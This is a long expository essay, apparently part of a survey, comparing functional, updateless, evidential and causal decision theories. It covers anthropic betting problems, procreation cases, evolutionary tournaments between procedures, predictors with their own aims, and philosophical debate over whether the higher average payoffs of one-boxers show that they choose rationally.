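Armstrong's *anthropic decision theory* avoids the dispute between halfers and thirders by using the ordinary probability of each world, which is ½ for the coin, without adjusting it for the agent's own existence. The agent looks for a *self-confirming linking*, a restriction on what she and another agent might jointly do that turns out to be true if both believe it. Twins in a prisoner's dilemma who believe that they will choose alike both cooperate, which makes the belief true, whereas twins who believe that they will choose differently both defect, which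 makes it false. Once the agent accepts a self-confirming linking, she maximises her expected utility given that it holds.

Armstrong calls this the anthropic version of UDT and FDT. He also assumes that agents should make the same choice in problems that differ only in their history. The two agents the machine creates on tails should therefore follow the plan that an original agent would have made for them before the toss, even though no such agent existed.

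The highest price for the ticket then depends only on what the agents care about. Those who value the total, or who give their winnings to a shared cause, pay up to 2/3. Those who value the average among copies pay up to ½. If they also include *N* other people in the average, the limit is

(2 + 2*N*) / (4 + 3*N*)

which is about 0.65 when there are ten others and approaches 2/3 as *N* grows. SSA has a parallel difficulty, because adding outsiders to an agent's reference class moves her probability of tails from ½ towards 2/3.

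Averaging can also make agents appear pessimistic. Suppose humanity has an even chance of surviving, with 100 people ever living if it does and 10 if it doesn't. One coupon pays £1 if humanity survives, and another pays £1 if an unrelated fair coin lands heads. To an agent who values average wealth, the survival coupon is worth ½ × 1/100 = £0.005, and the coin coupon is worth ½ × (½ × 1/100 + ½ × 1/10) = £0.0275, over five times as much. She thinks survival and heads are equally likely, but values the survival coupon less because a pound raises the average less when there are more people.

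Selfishness turns out to be harder to define than altruism. Armstrong imagines two otherwise identical agents, Sleeping Beauty and Snow White. Heads creates one of them at random, and tails creates both. If Beauty cares only about the physical person called Sleeping Beauty, a world that contains only Snow White is worth 0 to her. Buying is then worth

¼ × (−*x*) + ¼ × 0 + ½ × (1 − *x*) = ½ − 3*x*/4

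so she pays up to 2/3. If she identifies with whichever of the two exists on heads, both heads worlds are worth −*x*, and she pays only up to ½.

### Caring only about oneself

Wei Dai raises a more basic problem about selfishness in the comments on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. A UDT agent's utility function is defined over whole histories of the world, which include everything that happens to everyone but don't mark any one person as "me". The agent can therefore care about a named person or about all her copies, but not about whoever she turns out to be. In Dai's view, UDT makes agents altruistic towards their copies.

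Dai's example is *Bomb*, on the reading where the predictor's simulation also sees a bomb in Left. An agent who sees the bomb can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares only about "me". If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, taking Left will burn her to death. She should therefore take Right. UDT can't give this answer, because the simulation and the real person belong to the same history, and a UDT agent values that history the same way whichever of them she is. Dai thinks humans plausibly have such selfish values, so he counts this as a problem for UDT as a theory for humans. He is less worried about AI, since he sees little sense in building a system with such values.

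One commenter replies that even a selfish person would want, before opening her eyes, to bind herself to taking Left. On this view, Right seems correct only because she failed to make a commitment that would have benefited her. Dai accepts that she would want to make this commitment. But if she hasn't made it, he doesn't know how to persuade her that taking Right is irrational, unless somebody can show that her values are mistaken.

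The same commenter then suggests that the agent could adopt UDT after seeing the bomb, with a utility function that counts only copies who have seen one and made no commitment. She would then take Right. Dai agrees that this is consistent, but she would no longer be selfish in the original sense. Her new values might seem alien to her, and she probably couldn't make the change binding without some way of modifying herself.

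Another suggestion in the thread is to turn selfish values into values that UDT can use by adding up what each copy would want for herself. In the ticket example, this gives the total profit and a highest price of 2/3. Averaging the copies' wishes within each world would give a highest price of 1/2. Selfishness alone doesn't determine which to use, so the translation requires a choice between the same two weightings.

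### Procreation

So far the agents' choices haven't affected how many of them exist. They do in Schwarz's *Procreation*, where a son and his father probably face the same choice about having children. Schwarz gives no numbers, so we'll assume that a childless life is worth 10, a life with children 2, and never existing 0. We'll also assume that each parent has one child, that everyone in a family line follows the same procedure, and that nobody can tell which generation he belongs to. We count six generations.

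An FDT agent who thinks he is equally likely to occupy any of the six places in the line procreates. If his function returns "procreate", he exists and gets 2. If it returns "refrain", only the founder exists, so he has a one in six chance of getting 10, which is worth 1.67. A CDT agent knows that he exists and that he can't affect his father's choice, so he refrains and the line ends with its founder.

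| | FDT line | CDT line |
|---|---|---|
| People who exist | 6 | 1 |
| Average per person who exists | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 10 |
| Average per place in the line | 2 | 1.67 |

CDT lines have five times the average utility of FDT lines, but a smaller total. The totals would be equal after five generations, and CDT would be ahead after fewer. In the comments on *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz says he doesn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in cases like this. The total is one such sense, and so is the average over all six places if we count people who were never born as having a utility of 0.

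UDT agents who value the average among people who exist refrain from procreating and get an average of 10. Those who value the total procreate and get a total of 12. One could therefore report that UDT beats FDT by 10 to 2, or that FDT beats UDT by 12 to 10, just by choosing which UDT agents to compare and how to score them.

Several commenters dispute the example itself. One objects that the FDT line must have a founder. If he knows that no FDT ancestor's choice led to his birth, he has no reason to procreate, so he refrains and the FDT line ties with the CDT line at 10. Another objects that the two agents face different problems, since the CDT agent chooses between a good life and a bad one, and the FDT agent between a bad life and none. Schwarz answers a similar complaint by pointing out that the agent only needs reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. With these numbers,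 an FDT agent procreates if he is more than 80% confident that his existence depends on what his function returns.

### Several reference classes

Once the weighting is settled, all the agents in the ticket example have the same goal, so a UDT agent can treat them as one player and look for the best policy. This doesn't work if different agents average over different people.

Suppose the machine copies two people, Ann and Bob, making one copy of each on heads and two of each on tails. Each person's copies value only their own group's total profit. Tickets cost 60 cents if one group buys and 70 cents if both do. A group gains 10 cents per run if it buys alone and loses 5 cents per run if both buy. Each group should therefore buy if the other refuses and refuse if the other buys, so neither has a policy that is best whatever the other does. The conflict remains if their reference classes overlap,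 for example because both also value the profits of a third person, Carol, whom the tickets don't affect.

Choosing by a self-confirming linking wouldn't settle who gets to buy. Armstrong notes that agents who aren't identical may disagree about how to divide the gains from cooperating, which turns the decision into a negotiation. He regards anthropic decision theory as incomplete without an agreed method of dividing those gains. On this view, agents who share one reference class can use UDT to find the best policy, but a problem with several overlapping classes belongs to game theory.

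## Mixed populations in which procedures compete

Whether Ann's copies should buy a ticket depends on whether Bob's copies buy one. Similarly, whenever agents who follow different procedures meet, the average utility of each procedure depends on how common that procedure is.

Suppose the members of a large population are paired at random, and each pair plays a prisoner's dilemma once. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. A share *p* of the agents follow FDT, and the rest always defect, as selfish CDT agents do in this game.

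### Whether agents recognise each other

If every agent can tell what kind of opponent she has met, FDT agents cooperate with each other and defect against defectors. They average 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 2*p*. Nobody cooperates with defectors, so defectors average 1. FDT agents are ahead however few of them there are, but their lead of 2*p* is small when they are rare.

If agents can't tell which procedure an opponent uses, an FDT agent has to give the same answer to everyone. When her function returns "cooperate", she gets 3 from other FDT agents and nothing from defectors, for an average of 3*p*, where *p* is the share of FDT agents. When it returns "defect", the whole population defects and she gets 1. Cooperating is therefore better for her once *p* exceeds 1/3. But when FDT agents cooperate, defectors get 5 from each of them and 1 from each other, for an average of 5*p* + (1 − *p*) =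 1 + 4*p*. This is more than the FDT agents' 3*p* at any value of *p*.

| Share of FDT agents | Recognised: FDT agents | Recognised: defectors | Unrecognised: FDT agents | Unrecognised: defectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1 | 1 (they defect) | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 0.9 | 2.8 | 1 | 2.7 | 4.6 |

If UDT agents replaced the FDT agents, they would get the same averages. So would EDT agents, if each treated her choice as evidence only about others of her own kind.

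FDT agents can do slightly better by randomising. If they cooperate with probability *x*, they average 1 + (4*p* − 1)*x* − *px*². They maximise this average by cooperating some of the time when *p* is between 1/4 and 1/2, and all of the time when *p* is at least 1/2. At *p* = 1/3, cooperating half the time averages about 1.08, whereas always cooperating and always defecting both average 1. The defectors average 1 + 4*px*, which is more than the FDT agents average whenever *x* is above zero.

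### Beating one's alternative and beating one's rivals

When half the agents follow FDT and nobody can recognise anyone, FDT agents average 1.5 and defectors average 3. FDT agents would average only 1 if they all defected, so they have chosen well among their options, even though they do much worse than the defectors. Both comparisons are legitimate, but only the first alternative, an average of 1, was open to FDT agents. They couldn't get 3 by defecting, because defectors average 3 only while FDT agents cooperate.

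This is also why the proof that UDT agents have the highest average utility doesn't apply here. The proof requires that two agents with the same policy get the same utility in the same circumstances. But "always defect" gives a utility of 1 + 4*p* to a defector among cooperating FDT agents, and would give the FDT agents a utility of 1 if they adopted it.

*99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample* (Yudkowsky 2016) discusses an extreme version, which Wei Dai proposed as a counterexample to the claim that procedures like FDT lose nothing compared with CDT. Ninety-nine agents follow logical decision theory (LDT), Yudkowsky's name for the family that includes FDT and UDT, and one follows CDT. Each agent plays the prisoner's dilemma once against every other agent, without knowing the other's code. The LDT agents cooperate, because if they defected they would also be defecting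 against each other, and the CDT agent defects against all of them.

A commenter, Jaime Sevilla Molina, does not see how LDT loses. In his version, mutual cooperation pays 2 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets nothing. An LDT agent scores 196 by cooperating and would score 99 if all the LDT agents defected. He gives 198 and 100 for these scores because he slightly miscounted the opponents. The CDT agent scores 297. He says the LDT agents would lose only if the prize were for outscoring the CDT agent, which he considers a rigged game.

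Yudkowsky replies that the CDT agent's advantage doesn't come from anything particular to CDT. A single agent running LDT-Prime, a slight variant of LDT that doesn't see its decisions as correlated with the others', would also defect and score as well as the CDT agent. That is true, but LDT-Prime also succeeds only while it is rare, because the decisions in a population of LDT-Primes would be correlated and the agents would have to cooperate again.

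Yudkowsky also argues that the tournament is unfair, because an LDT agent faces 98 opponents who mirror her and the CDT agent faces none. He compares it to a $20 bill lying in the street, where somebody has already bombed an orphanage if LDT's output is to pick up the bill. A CDT agent takes the money and thinks anyone could have had it. But mirroring opponents turn up wherever a procedure is popular, whereas a villain has to arrange the orphanage case. Yudkowsky concedes that the tournament looks like a fairly natural way for a CDT agent to do better.

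### Selection by relative payoff

Natural selection comes close to the game that Sevilla Molina calls rigged. If agents leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs, what matters to a procedure's share is how its average compares with everyone else's. In the population without recognition, the average over all agents is 1 + 3*p* − *p*², so the share of cooperating FDT agents in the next generation is

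*p*′ = 3*p*² / (1 + 3*p* − *p*²)

The share of FDT agents falls from one half to one third in a single generation, or from 90% to 31% in five. If these agents always cooperated, their share would keep falling towards zero. But FDT agents who know the shares and can't randomise stop cooperating once theirs is below one third. Everyone then gets a payoff of 1, so selection no longer changes the shares. FDT survives in about a third of the population, but its agents no longer cooperate. With recognition, selection favours FDT agents, and their share grows from one half to two thirds in one generation.

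Recognition doesn't always save them, though. Suppose chance puts agents in groups of three, and everyone knows what kind the others are. An agent can either give each of the other two 3 offspring or give herself 2. An FDT agent gives whenever at least one of the others follows FDT, because getting 3 in return is better than keeping 2. A defector grouped with two FDT agents then collects 3 + 3 + 2 = 8, while they get 3 each. The averages are

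A(FDT) = 2 + 2*p* + 2*p*²

A(defect) = 2 + 6*p*²

FDT agents do better than their competitors when their share of the population, *p*, is below 1/2 and worse when it is above 1/2, so the population settles at an even split, with everyone averaging a utility of 3.5. A population made up only of FDT agents would average 6.

A stricter kind of agent gives only if both of the others are of her kind. These agents average 2 + 4*p*² and hold the defectors to 2, so they take over. But at a half share they average 3, less than the 3.5 that FDT agents average at the same share. When two of them are grouped with a defector, they forgo the gain from giving to each other because the defector would gain more. An FDT agent who wants as many children as possible has no reason to do that, but one who wants as many descendants as possible many generations later may well have a reason.

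### Topper's simulations

Topper (2020), in *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment*, simulated contests of this kind in a population of 10,000 agents, with birth and death rates of 1% and a mutation rate of 0.1%. The prisoner's dilemma included FDT agents, CDT agents (who always defect) and agents who always cooperate. FDT agents received a signal of their opponent's type that was right 90% of the time, and cooperated when it indicated another FDT agent. In the first generation, the FDT agents averaged 6.8, the defectors 6.1 and the cooperators 3.1.

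Payoffs of 10 for defecting alone, 7 for mutual cooperation, 4 for mutual defection and 1 for cooperating alone reproduce all three figures, if the kinds start out equal in number and wrong signals are split evenly between the other two types. In that game, cooperating always costs an agent 3 and gives her opponent 6. With a share *p* of FDT agents, their lead over the defectors is

2.55*p* − 0.15

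which is 0.7 when *p* is one third. The lead grows as FDT spreads, so selection favours it more and more. When FDT agents make up less than 1 in 17 of the population, however, they are behind, because they waste more on defectors they mistake for friends than they gain from each other.

Topper varied the contest by weakening the signal, drawing the payoffs at random, and starting with 90% CDT agents, and judged that FDT performs well in classical games. With the payoffs above and a 90% CDT start, FDT agents lead by about 0.1 if they make up all of the remaining tenth, but trail by about 0.02 if they make up only half of it. With equal starting numbers, FDT agents lead only if the signal is right more than two thirds of the time.

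In the transparent Newcomb problem, each agent faces the predictor alone, so an FDT agent's payoff doesn't depend on how many others follow FDT. Topper also tried a beauty contest, a game in which players do well by anticipating each other's choices. Both procedures survived in that game, at about 78% and 22% of the population.

Topper left out EDT, citing its unpopularity, and didn't enter UDT either. One reader complained online that the paper avoided EDT and compared FDT only with CDT, which the reader considered obviously inferior. The complaint is fair, since the results are no evidence that FDT does better than EDT, or that UDT does better than FDT. But adding the missing procedures to the prisoner's dilemma might not have shown much, because EDT agents with the same signal would have the same reason to cooperate with their own kind, and UDT agents would choose the same policy as FDT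 agents. The transparent Newcomb problem would have distinguished EDT from FDT, because ordinary EDT agents take both boxes.

A more serious limit is that no agent in the prisoner's dilemma could fake the signal. On the payoffs above, a defector who gave off the FDT signal as reliably as a real FDT agent would average 9.4 against FDT agents, who average 6.7 against each other. Such mutants would spread, and the contest would become the version without recognition.

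No later tournament seems to include EDT, FDT and UDT together. The nearest recent model, in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), concerns how an agent might come to rely on similarity without being programmed to. Its agents are uncertain about both their own policy and their environment, and their beliefs about the two can be coupled. In the twin prisoner's dilemma, an agent with coupled beliefs cooperates if it has proof that its opponent is an exact copy, while an agent defects if it treats its policy and environment as separate. The learned belief takes the place of FDT's graph. In a mixed population, such an agent would also have to learn which opponents resemble it.

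### Hostile environments and altruistic CDT agents

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz accepts that it is reasonable to ask which procedure an engineer should build into an agent so that it does best over its lifetime, but he denies that the answer has to be FDT. If someone wants to punish FDT agents by giving them worse options than CDT agents get, the engineer would be wise to build something else.

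Yudkowsky and Soares would call that environment unfair, but unfair penalties still affect selection. When FDT agents are rare, even a small penalty can outweigh their advantage. In the first prisoner's dilemma with recognition, their lead is 2*p*, so if they are 5% of the population, a penalty of just over 0.1 per game puts them behind.

Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma arguably came up often in our evolutionary past, so one might expect selection to have favoured agents who refuse to pay and who cooperate. Schwarz argues that changing what agents want would achieve this just as well as changing how they decide. A CDT agent who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own stays silent. One who is proud enough to prefer ruining both herself and the blackmailer to paying will refuse, and a blackmailer who knows this leaves her alone. For a world like ours,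 Schwarz would build a CDT agent who cares what happens to others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises. He credits this evolutionary account to others, and especially recommends Brian Skyrms's *Evolution of the Social Contract* and a chapter of Simon Blackburn's *Ruling Passions*.

Suppose mutual cooperation pays 3 points each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and when only one agent defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. A CDT agent who values each of her opponent's points at more than 2/3 of one of her own cooperates whatever she expects her opponent to do. But selection depends only on her own points. If agents cannot recognise one another and a fraction *p* of them cooperate, she averages 3*p* while defectors average 1 + 4*p*. She is worse placed than an FDT agent because she keeps cooperating when her kind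 becomes rare.

Altruists need to meet each other more often than they would by chance. Suppose half of all meetings are with one's own kind and the rest are random. If *p* is the share of cooperators, cooperators then average 1.5 + 1.5*p* and defectors 1 + 2*p*, so cooperators do better whenever *p* is below 1. FDT agents who cooperated would gain just as much. Selection acts on behavior, so it can't favor selfish FDT agents over altruistic CDT agents, or the reverse, in situations where they behave alike. This weakens the evolutionary argument for FDT but doesn't provide one for CDT.

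### Predictors with aims of their own

In Newcomb's problem, the predictor is usually part of the environment, with no stake in the outcome. Neal (2026) specifies the problem in unusual detail in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, a defence of CDT. The predictor fills the boxes by a fixed rule, and the participants don't care about the predictor's wealth. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) simulates an agent that plans for the worst case among the possibilities it can't rule out. The predictor there reads the agent's probability of one-boxing, has a set accuracy, and has nothing to gain or lose. One-boxing is best when that accuracy is above 0.55.

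The older idea of *perfect prediction* comes closer to treating the predictor as a player. *Perfect Prediction Equilibrium* (2014) starts from Newcomb's problem and develops a theory of games in which players foresee each other's decisions and each maximises their own utility. It contrasts this theory with subgame perfect equilibrium, the standard solution for such games. Subgame perfect equilibrium assumes that a different decision now would leave the past unchanged, as a two-boxer does.

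Giving the predictor even a modest aim can reverse the ranking of one-boxers and two-boxers. Suppose she wants to be right as often as possible, and has a test that identifies either kind of agent correctly 99% of the time. If one-boxers are between 1% and 99% of the population, she should follow the test, and the averages are the usual $990,000 for one-boxers and $11,000 for two-boxers. If 99.5% of 100,000 agents are one-boxers, however, the test labels 495 two-boxers and 995 one-boxers as two-boxers. Most agents with that label are one-boxers, so she will be right more often if she ignores the test and fills every box. One-boxers then get $1,000,000 and two-boxers get $1,001,000.

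A few two-boxers can therefore profit from the one-boxers' reputation. If selection favors agents who earn more, the two-boxers' share grows to about 1%, at which point the predictor starts using her test again. FDT agents have no reason to two-box, because if they all did, she would leave every box empty. Neal excludes this case by requiring the predictor to be equally reliable about both kinds of participant. He also discusses Isaac Levi's earlier observation that a high overall success rate doesn't guarantee equal reliability.

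The blackmailer from Yudkowsky and Soares's example has more obvious aims. She gains $1,000 from a victim who pays and loses $1,000,000 on one who refuses. Suppose she can't tell payers from refusers, so she writes to everyone or to no one, whichever is more profitable. Writing is profitable only if fewer than 1 in 1,001 people refuse. Above that share she writes to no one, and neither payers nor refusers lose anything. FDT agents who refuse save themselves $1,000 each, but they save every payer $1,000 too, so they don't come out ahead. Below that share she writes to everyone. Refusers then lose $1,000,000 each and payers lose $1,000, so FDT agents pay if they know how few they are.

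This assumes that the blackmailer adapts to her victims. If she could convince everyone that she would send letters no matter how many people refused, FDT agents would do better to pay, whatever their share of the population, and she would collect $1,000 from each of them. With a fixed predictor, the problem description specifies who adapts to whom. When both sides are choosing policies, each would prefer that the other adapt, and the average utility for either procedure depends on which side does.

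## What a higher average shows about rational choice

Even when everyone agrees which procedure has the higher average, concluding that its followers choose rationally takes a further step. Philosophers first argued about this step when comparing EDT with CDT, and now argue about it for FDT and UDT too.

### The argument and its premises

David Lewis reported in 1981 that one-boxers liked to taunt two-boxers by asking, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ian Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb’s Problem* (2019), sets out the taunt as an inference to the best explanation:

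1. In Newcomb's problem, agents who follow EDT are richer on average than agents who follow CDT.
2. The best explanation is that EDT gives rational advice and CDT gives irrational advice.
3. Therefore, in Newcomb's problem, EDT gives rational advice and CDT doesn't.

FDT or UDT could replace EDT without changing the form of the argument. The premises of a shorter version are that rational agents maximise their expected return and that one-boxing does this. Wells rejects this version because the "expected return" is an average conditional on the act, so claiming that rational agents maximise it is the same as claiming that they follow EDT.

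The first premise is true if everyone enters before the prediction and the predictor is equally reliable about both kinds of agent. Defenders of CDT accept it and dispute the second. Allan Gibbard and William Harper gave the standard reply in 1978, and Lewis endorsed it. They argue that when box B is empty, the most anyone can get is $1,000, and two-boxers get it. When box B is full, one-boxers leave behind $1,000 they could have taken. The predictor gives better options to the people she expects to choose irrationally, so one-boxers end up rich because of the options they were given, even though they choose badly.

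Wells supports this reply with a case he calls *Bluecomb*, which works like MacAskill's case of the Scots and the English. An observer fills box B only for people with blue eyes, who happen to one-box more often than others. One-boxers are much richer, but nobody would say this is because one-boxing is wise. The predictor in Newcomb's problem might use a brain scan to look for some property that one-boxers tend to have, and Wells thinks this property plays the same role as blue eyes.

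If an experimenter assigned procedures at random beforehand, one-boxers would stay ahead only in Newcomb's problem, provided that the property the predictor scans for comes from how they decide. So in Newcomb's problem, the procedure does explain the money. But Wells could accept this and still reject the second premise. If a parent could turn a child's eyes blue before the observer came, the parent would be sensible to do so, but the child would still be foolish to leave the $1,000. The argument works only if agents are rich because they chose well from the options they had.

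Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, calls the causal reply the "opportunity defence". He compares it with Harry Frankfurt's cases, in which a bystander would have made someone act as she did but never needed to intervene. Philosophers who use these cases typically claim that the person had no opportunity to act otherwise. Ahmed argues that anyone who accepts this claim can't also use the opportunity defence. The defence is still available to people who reject the claim.

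Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, argues that EDT agents' wealth in Newcomb problems doesn't vindicate EDT, because their success doesn't generalise. In the termite letter case, for example, EDT agents pay, and they lose $990 more on average than people who refuse.

### Wells's coin toss

Wells thinks the argument from riches can work when the agents had an *equal opportunity* to succeed. An agent's *circumstance* is how the things she cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. In Newcomb's problem, it includes whether box B is full. Agents can't control their circumstances, so Wells thinks a difference in wealth reflects on their choices only if it doesn't come from a systematic difference in their circumstances.

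His *Newcomb Coin Toss* is supposed to meet this condition. A fair coin determines whether a box contains a cheque for $6,000 or an invoice for $4,000. The agent must either take the box for free or buy it for $3,000, which gets her nothing extra. After the toss, a predictor predicts her choice and sets a light. The light is on if the box contains the cheque and the predictor expects her to take it for free. It is off if the box contains the invoice and the predictor expects her to buy it. In the other two cases, the predictor tosses another fair coin to set the light. The agent can look at the light before she chooses, or pay $2,000 to choose without looking.

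Suppose the predictor is always right, and an EDT agent, Eva, sees that the light is on. If she buys the box, the predictor must have expected her to, and the light would then be on only if the box contained the cheque. Buying is therefore worth $6,000 − $3,000 = $3,000. If she takes the box for free, there is a 2/3 chance that it contains the cheque, so she expects 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000, or about $2,667. Similar reasoning applies when the light is off:

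| | Buy the box | Take it for free |
|---|---|---|
| Light on | $3,000 | $2,667 |
| Light off | −$3,667 | −$4,000 |

If Eva looks at the light, she therefore buys the box whatever it shows. Before she looks, however, her choice is no evidence about what the box contains, so buying is worth −$2,000 and taking it for free is worth $1,000. She foresees that she will buy the box if she looks, so she pays the $2,000 fee to prevent this, then takes the box for free and averages −$1,000. Casey, a CDT agent, looks at the light, takes the box for free and averages $1,000. With these sums, Eva buys after looking only if the predictor is right more than about 96.8% of the time.

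The coin gives everyone the same chance of a cheque, so Wells concludes that Eva is poorer because EDT gives her bad advice. Someone might reply that Eva would do as well as Casey if she could bind herself to take the box for free after looking. Wells answers that Casey can't bind herself either, so Eva's inability to do so can't explain why she does worse.

FDT and UDT agents also average $1,000, since the coin doesn't depend on their decision function. Updateless EDT agents do too, because under the prior their policy is no evidence about what the box contains. As with the termite letter, agents lose money here only if they both update and treat their own acts as evidence.

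Arif Ahmed replied to Wells in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* (2020). He says Wells hasn't presented a decision problem in which his own main claim is true. Ahmed derives four possible problems from the example and argues that EDT agents do at least as well as CDT agents in each, though they typically have better opportunities. He also gives a case in which CDT agents have the same opportunities as EDT agents and end up worse off.

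Weatherson (2024) explains Ahmed's complaint in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*. Eva knows at the first stage that she will follow EDT at the second, while Casey knows that she will follow CDT, so they have different evidence when they decide whether to look.

The numbers partly support this. For Eva, looking is worth −$2,000 and paying the fee −$1,000. For Casey, looking is worth $1,000 and paying the fee −$1,000. Eva chose the better of her two options at the first stage, and neither would have given her Casey's average. She could have matched it by looking and then taking the box for free, and only her own later choice would have prevented that. Whether Eva and Casey had equal opportunities therefore depends on whether an opportunity is a single act or a whole plan.

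Weatherson isn't convinced that Ahmed's criticism is fair. In Newcomb's problem, an EDT agent believes box B is full and a CDT agent believes it is empty. If it is unfair to compare agents whose expectations about their own choices give them different beliefs, then the original argument against CDT is unfair too.

### What an opportunity is for FDT and UDT agents

Whether UDT agents' higher average favours UDT over FDT also depends on what an opportunity is. If an opportunity is a policy, all agents in Demski's single-player games have equal opportunities, because they have the same policies available and each policy is worth the same to anyone who adopts it. Agents with a lower average have therefore chosen a worse policy. On this view, the $4,950 that UDT agents average in counterfactual mugging is evidence against updateful FDT, whose followers refuse to pay and average nothing.

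Suppose instead that an opportunity is an act available in the agent's causal circumstance, as Wells thinks. Updateful FDT agents never have the chance to receive the $10,000 that UDT agents receive on heads, so their lower average doesn't show that they chose badly. This definition also rules out comparisons based on the transparent Newcomb problem. Wells discusses an invented "insane theory" whose followers look inside box B and one-box whatever they see. They end up richer than EDT agents who pay to avoid looking, but he attributes this to the "golden opportunities" the predictor gives them. He would presumably give the same explanation for the wealth of UDT agents who see a full box and leave the $1,000.

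UDT agents keep some of their advantage even under Wells's condition. In the example where a coin toss determines whether a machine creates one agent or two, nobody predicts what the agents will do. FDT agents who update on their existence pay 75 cents for a ticket and lose an average of 12.5 cents per world, while UDT agents refuse. The machine offers every agent the same ticket, so the UDT agents' advantage doesn't come from a better offer.

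Dai's problem, in which two copies each get $10 if they choose different letters, is less clear. If two action-level FDT agents both choose A, either could have won by choosing B. So every copy has a winning letter available, whichever procedure she follows, but which letter wins depends on the other copy's choice. UDT agents' success counts in their favor if equal opportunity requires equally good options, but not if it requires identical circumstances.

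Between UDT and policy-level FDT, which tie, there is no difference in average to explain.

A defender of FDT could reject Wells's condition altogether, because it treats everything an agent doesn't cause as luck. An FDT agent thinks that whether the box is full depends on the output of her decision function, so she would consider a full box partly her own doing. Deciding whether two agents had equal opportunities therefore requires a view about what depends on an agent's decision, the same issue that made it hard to define a fair problem.

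### A case where EDT agents are poorer

Weatherson gives another example in which EDT agents do worse than some CDT agents. He doesn't intend it as an argument against EDT, but as a reason to distrust arguments from riches in general. A fair coin lands, and only the agent sees the result. She then announces "up" or "down". A demon who has predicted her policy hears this and tries to guess how the coin landed. If her announcement gives it no information, or surprises it, the demon guesses at random. The agent's payoffs are:

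| Coin | Announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | up | 40 | 400 |
| heads | down | 0 | 0 |
| tails | up | 40 | 28 |
| tails | down | 0 | 44 |

On heads, "up" is better whatever the demon guesses. On tails, an EDT agent expects 44 from saying "down", because the demon will have predicted it and will guess tails. She expects 34 from saying "up", because the demon will learn nothing and guess at random. She therefore says "down", and EDT agents average ½ × 40 + ½ × 44 = 42. Under a version of CDT developed by Dmitri Gallow, agents say "up" on tails as well. The demon always has to guess at random, so these agents average ½ × 220 + ½ × 34 = 127.

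If we replace the payoff of 400 with *x*, Gallow's agents average (108 + *x*)/4, which is more than 42 only if *x* exceeds 60. But *x* is a payoff on heads, and the two theories disagree only about what to do on tails. The value of *x* doesn't affect what either theory recommends there, so it is a coincidence that one does better. Weatherson concludes that defenders of EDT can't coherently use arguments from riches. He suspects the same is true of every theory that evaluates choices only by what can still happen, but leaves open whether other theories can use them.

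UDT agents choose the policy with the highest average payoff. Of the four deterministic policies, always saying "up" averages 127, saying "up" only on heads averages 42, and the other two average 14 and 11. A UDT agent limited to these policies therefore always says "up", but if *x* were below 60, she would say "down" on tails. FDT agents who don't update do the same, while those who update on tails compare 34 with 44 and say "down". Defenders of UDT can use the argument from riches consistently, but it gives no reason to prefer UDT to someone who doesn't already judge policies by their average payoff.

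### Judging acts and judging agents

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill offers a way to accept the averages without accepting the conclusion about acts. He calls anything a theory evaluates an *evaluative focal point*. Theories usually evaluate acts, but they can also evaluate characters, motives, dispositions or sets of rules, some directly and others indirectly. Brad Hooker's rule-consequentialism, for example, judges sets of rules by their consequences but acts by whether they follow the best rules, so a right act need not have the best consequences.

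MacAskill also distinguishes a *criterion of rightness* from a decision procedure. In chess, the standard for winning is checkmate, but players do better if they follow rules such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing, but people may produce more of it by following a rule against lying than by trying to calculate the effects of every lie.

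MacAskill thinks Yudkowsky and Soares mostly ask which decision procedure is best for an agent to run, and then judge acts by whether they conform to it. EDT and CDT are criteria of rightness that judge acts directly, so he finds it odd to compare FDT with them as rivals.

MacAskill proposes *global expected utility theory*, on which the right option for any focal point, such as an act or a disposition, is the one that maximises expected utility. He prefers a causal version, global CDT. Suppose an agent will face Newcomb's predictor next week. A disposition to one-box is worth $990,000 to her and a disposition to two-box is worth $11,000, so one-boxing is the right disposition. But once the predictor has made the prediction, taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, so two-boxing is the right act. The best disposition therefore leads to a wrong act, but MacAskill doesn't regard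 this as a contradiction, because the disposition is rational and the act isn't.

He likewise says that defecting in the prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though the right sort of person to be is one who cooperates, for example because other people can tell what she is like or because she will face more such dilemmas.

An engineer who used global CDT to choose an agent's policy before any observation or prediction would pick the policy with the highest expected utility on the prior, as UDT does. But the two can disagree about dispositions adopted after that point. A disposition adopted today can't affect yesterday's prediction, so someone who has already seen tails in counterfactual mugging gains nothing in that problem by becoming disposed to pay. Global CDT then favours a disposition to refuse, while UDT still favours paying.

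A June 2026 post, *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong*, also distinguishes beneficial dispositions from rational acts. It describes a predictor who puts everyone to sleep and wakes only the people she expects to cut off their own leg thirty years after waking. She is right 99.9% of the time. If waking is worth *W* and losing a leg costs *L*, people who would cut off their leg average 0.999(*W* − *L*) and everyone else averages 0.001*W*. The first group does better if *L* is less than about 99.9% of *W*. But someone who has been awake for thirty years can't make herself any more likely to have woken up, and the post says it would be crazy for her to cut off her leg.

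The author also argues that FDT agents don't always get the most utility, since a government could torture them. A commenter replies that such worlds don't count against a claim about fair problems, but the author thinks Newcomb's problem is unfair in the same way. The author adds that EDT agents do better on average in the smoking lesion problem, but this holds only if the lesion influences which theory people follow.

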